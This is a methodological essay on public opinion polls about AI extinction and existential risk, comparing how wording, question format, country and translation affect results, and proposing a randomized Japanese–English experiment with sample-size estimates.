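No published survey seems to have asked random groups the same question with only the word “existential”, “catastrophic” or “extinction” changed. English-language pollsters tend to avoid “existential”. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to choose the dangers “most likely to cause human extinction”. In 2023, 46 per cent of the 20,810 Americans YouGov polled were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing “the end of the human race on Earth”. Such questions show what people think about extinction but not how they understand the word “existential”.

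In one poll of American voters that covered roughly all three ideas, 86 per cent thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 76 per cent thought it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The percentages fall as the harm gets worse, as one would expect. But the first two questions are about what could happen and the third is about what governments should do, so the drop can't be attributed to the choice of term.

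The form of a question can matter as much as its words. In a June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Asked for a percentage, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 26 per cent on average, with a median of 15 per cent and a most common answer of about 1 per cent. In an earlier poll that offered verbal categories, 66 per cent had chosen “not at all likely”. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 people online and asked them to name causes of human extinction unaided. Nine per cent named AI, compared with 17 per cent when people picked from a list. The Observatory had earlier used the open form and found 7 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the Netherlands, a smaller difference than that between the open and list forms in Britain.

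A poll's date matters too. The latest American figure on the Existential Risk Observatory's open question is 34 per cent. A German poll from 2023 and a Japanese one from 2026 could differ widely even with perfect translations.

The closest thing to a comparison of one AI question in two languages is a survey of students in Beijing. In April 2024 Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, put Chinese versions of questions from American polls to 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Asked how worried they were that AI might one day “pose a threat to the human race”, 17 per cent expressed worry and 64 per cent did not. In the American poll whose wording Corvino and Li followed, 17 per cent thought extinction by AI very likely and another 27 per cent somewhat likely.

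Corvino and Li tried to frame each question so that a person would answer it the same way in either language, but they report no back-translation. They used 前沿人工智能 (“frontier AI”) for “transformative AI”, which they say had no literal equivalent. They publish the questions in English, so it is unclear whether the students who ranked “existential risk” among AI's dangers had read 生存风险 or something else. The students and American adults both ranked AI last among causes of human extinction.

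### What else differs between countries

The students also differed from American adults in age, education and prior views of AI. Four-fifths of them expected AI to do more good than harm. They gave their WeChat identities to get paid, which may have made some of them careful about their answers. Any of these factors could produce a low level of worry even with a flawless questionnaire.

Larger surveys also show such background differences. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. In India, 89 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22 per cent in Greece. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), South-East Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and the most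 trusting of their governments to regulate it, so the two attitudes are hard to separate.

If a warning worried 60 per cent of Greeks and 30 per cent of Indians, the cause might be a harsher word in Greek. But Greeks might also worry more because they expect nobody to regulate AI, and Indians less because fewer of them have read about it. Statisticians can adjust for trust and news coverage if they have measured them, but not for everything that separates Greece from India. Back-translation can't remove these differences either, because it only makes the questions more alike.

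### An experiment that would isolate a word

Japanese suits such an experiment because two translations compete. 実存的リスク contains the philosophers' word for existence, while 存亡リスク is about surviving or perishing. Researchers could recruit people who read both Japanese and English well and assign each of them at random to one of four versions of a short warning about AI:

1. in English, with “existential risk to humanity”;
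2. in English, with “risk to humanity's survival”;
3. in Japanese, with 実存的リスク;
4. in Japanese, with 存亡リスク.

Everything else in the text stays the same. Readers first give their own level of concern as a number, then describe in their own words what the writer fears, then estimate how likely the writer thinks it is. This order keeps the later questions from giving away the meaning of the term. Two people sort the descriptions into death, permanent ruin, loss of meaning and other, without knowing which version each reader saw. A second translator back-translates the instructions.

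Comparing versions 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the Japanese term, because readers were assigned to them at random. Comparing versions 1 and 3 shows the effect of reading in Japanese rather than English among people with the same mixture of trust, news habits and opinions. That difference won't be the effect of one word, since people may answer more cautiously in a second language. The same design could compare 可能 with 将 among Chinese readers to test the Oxford statement's change from "may" to "will".

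The smaller the difference researchers want to detect, the more people they need. They usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. An experiment comparing two groups then needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² people in each, where *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. A modest difference is usually taken to be *d* = 0.2, which requires 392 people per group.

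| Difference to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% against 20% misunderstand the term (two groups) | 196 | 392 |
| A modest shift in concern between two terms (*d* = 0.2) | 392 | 1,568 |
| Half that shift (*d* = 0.1) | 1,568 | 6,272 |
| A gap between terms that is larger in one language by 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 |

The last three totals cover all four groups, before dropouts and failed attention checks. Hoes and Gilardi found an effect of about 0.25 points on a five-point scale when they compared five alarming headlines with none. That would be close to *d* = 0.2, assuming a standard deviation of about 1.2. Changing one term in one paragraph will probably have a smaller effect, so the third row is the more realistic target when measuring concern, and recruiting 6,000 fluent bilinguals would be expensive.

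The experiment in the first row would cost much less and needs no bilinguals. Researchers could show 392 ordinary Japanese readers one of the two terms and ask what the writer is afraid of. These readers would also suit that question better than bilinguals, who may already know “existential risk” and recognise it behind 実存的リスク.
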